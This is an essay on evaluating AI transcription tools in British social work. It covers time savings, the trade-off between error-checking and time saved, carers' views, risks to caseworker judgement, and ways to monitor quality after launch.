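AI transcription has moved through these steps unusually fast in British social work, so much of the evidence comes from tools already in use. The tools are appealing because social workers spend so much of their time on text-based work, at least 68% according to an estimate cited by Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*.

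In a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, described how the council came to buy an AI transcription tool. The council had first studied how children's social workers spent their time, and found that they worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for and spent a third of their time on administration. It considered hiring administrative staff but had no budget for them. In a pilot with the adult protection team, the tool saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council then trained 1,100 people and let them choose whether to use it. About 300 now use it regularly.

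This is a better start than most because the council has a baseline and plans to repeat the time study after a year. But the "up to nine hours" figure comes from one team, and people who save a lot of time are more likely to keep using a tool, so the 300 regular users' savings don't show what the other 800 would save.

Other evaluations report savings, with similar weaknesses. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an Alan Turing Institute study of 91 staff in three English councils, 11 of whom gave in-depth interviews. They worried about inaccuracies and assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct. The UK government built its own tool, Minute. In early tests in central government, it saved an hour on the minutes of a one-hour meeting, according to *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, a government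 page written before full quality checks were complete. Nuffield Trust's *Ambient voice technology in health care* finds consistent evidence that such tools reduce the time clinicians spend writing notes, but much less evidence about what happens next.

The time saved depends heavily on how carefully people check the drafts. At the same webinar, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that some social workers skimmed a draft in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Suppose writing a note by hand takes 40 minutes, and one AI draft in ten contains a serious error. Suppose also that a two-minute skim catches three in ten errors, and a 35-minute check catches nine in ten. Over 100 notes, skimming would save about 63 hours and leave seven serious errors in the records, while careful checking would save about eight hours and leave one. Skimming would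 therefore look better in an evaluation that measured only time.

The figures are invented because councils rarely measure the real ones. Councils would also need the error rate for notes that social workers write themselves. Parker (2026) points out in *Scribe and prejudice* that a checked AI draft could be as good as an overworked social worker's own notes, or better. A silent run could test this. Social workers would write their notes as usual while the tool drafted its own, and someone else would compare both with the recording.

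Social workers who save time also don't necessarily spend it with families. The Scottish council says it wants better relationships and isn't trying to cut costs, but some other areas have used the saved time to give social workers more cases. Parker reports that one team leader thought the time could eventually go toward meeting targets.

In a rare experiment on how carers view these tools, Meers and colleagues randomly assigned carers in England to read different descriptions of a care needs assessment. When an AI tool took the notes and the description didn't mention anyone checking them, carers rated the process much worse on nearly every measure. When a social worker checked the AI tool's summary, carers rated the process as more transparent than one with handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The experiment is fairly good evidence of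 what carers think is fair, but it can't show whether people would get the care they need or whether the social worker's check would be effective.

### When an easy tool weakens the record

A transcription tool that fits the working day well can obscure important information as well as invent things. Bruff described drafts that discussed the weather or someone's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific". Nobody in the study said that such errors had stayed in their own records, but several had seen them in colleagues' work, so some people are presumably too confident in their checking.

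A small error in these records can have a large effect because other people use them to make decisions. Joung, Nam and colleagues, in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, note that social work records help determine who is eligible for support and whose needs the welfare system recognises. They gave an AI note-taking tool to four South Korean social workers for two weeks. The tool brought up information that the social workers had missed in interviews, so it can also make records more complete. Four people are too few to tell whether this benefit outweighs the harm from errors.

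How a drafting tool affects judgement is harder to determine. One KidsAbility therapist organised information while typing it, and another relied on old notes to remember around 60 families. A caseworker may realise while writing up a visit that a mother's account doesn't match what her son said. If the tool's draft obscures the discrepancy, the caseworker may never notice it. But a caseworker who isn't taking notes may notice more during the visit. Staff in Dumfries and Galloway said they felt more present, and some had previously spent 30–40% of their time in complex meetings writing things down.

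Researchers could test this directly. A week after a visit, they could ask caseworkers with and without the tool what worried them most about the family, then compare the answers with the recording.

New staff may have the most to lose. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that junior workers learn to recognise bad work by doing routine tasks. A caseworker who has never written an assessment may be poorly prepared to check one. This warning is reasonable, but the paper is based on workshop discussions and contains no measurements of skills declining.

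Designers could make the tool fit the process a little less well by having it draft an account of what people said but leave the assessment section blank, so that the caseworker has to write it. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which AI does work that people can inspect and reverse, while people keep control of interpretation. Some staff would find the blank section annoying, and busy staff might use another chatbot to fill it in. But leaving it blank would protect the part of the note where a caseworker's judgement matters most.

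### Checking after launch

The UK government is developing Local Transcribe, a successor to Minute. According to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the team plans a trial with partner councils that will compare results with the councils' current way of working. It also plans to move away from periodic manual reviews and towards automatic monitoring of quality and bias. Automatic monitoring can cover every note, but it may miss errors that only someone who was in the room would recognise, so dropping manual reviews altogether would be risky.

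Wu and colleagues recommend keeping a "workflow record" of how staff did the work before the tool, what the tool may do, where people overrule it, what goes wrong, and how much time staff spend on checking and repair. Agencies would then see repair work that usually goes unnoticed until a researcher comes to watch. Keeping the record takes staff time, so a council might do better to fill it in for a few sample weeks each year.

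A single council would still struggle to measure rare errors. Suppose 2% of finished notes contain a serious invention. A council that compares 50 notes a month with their recordings will find one on average. In about a third of months it will find none and may think the problem has gone away. If 85 councils did the same and pooled their results, they would have 4,250 notes and about 85 errors each month. They could then begin to see whether the tool does worse with some accents, or whether a software update has introduced new mistakes.

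To learn whether families benefit, councils could introduce the tool to teams in random order and, for a few months, compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. This would take little extra effort because most councils can't train everyone at once anyway. Besides time and errors, councils should measure how often social workers see each family, how long people wait for support, and how often someone asks for a correction to their file.
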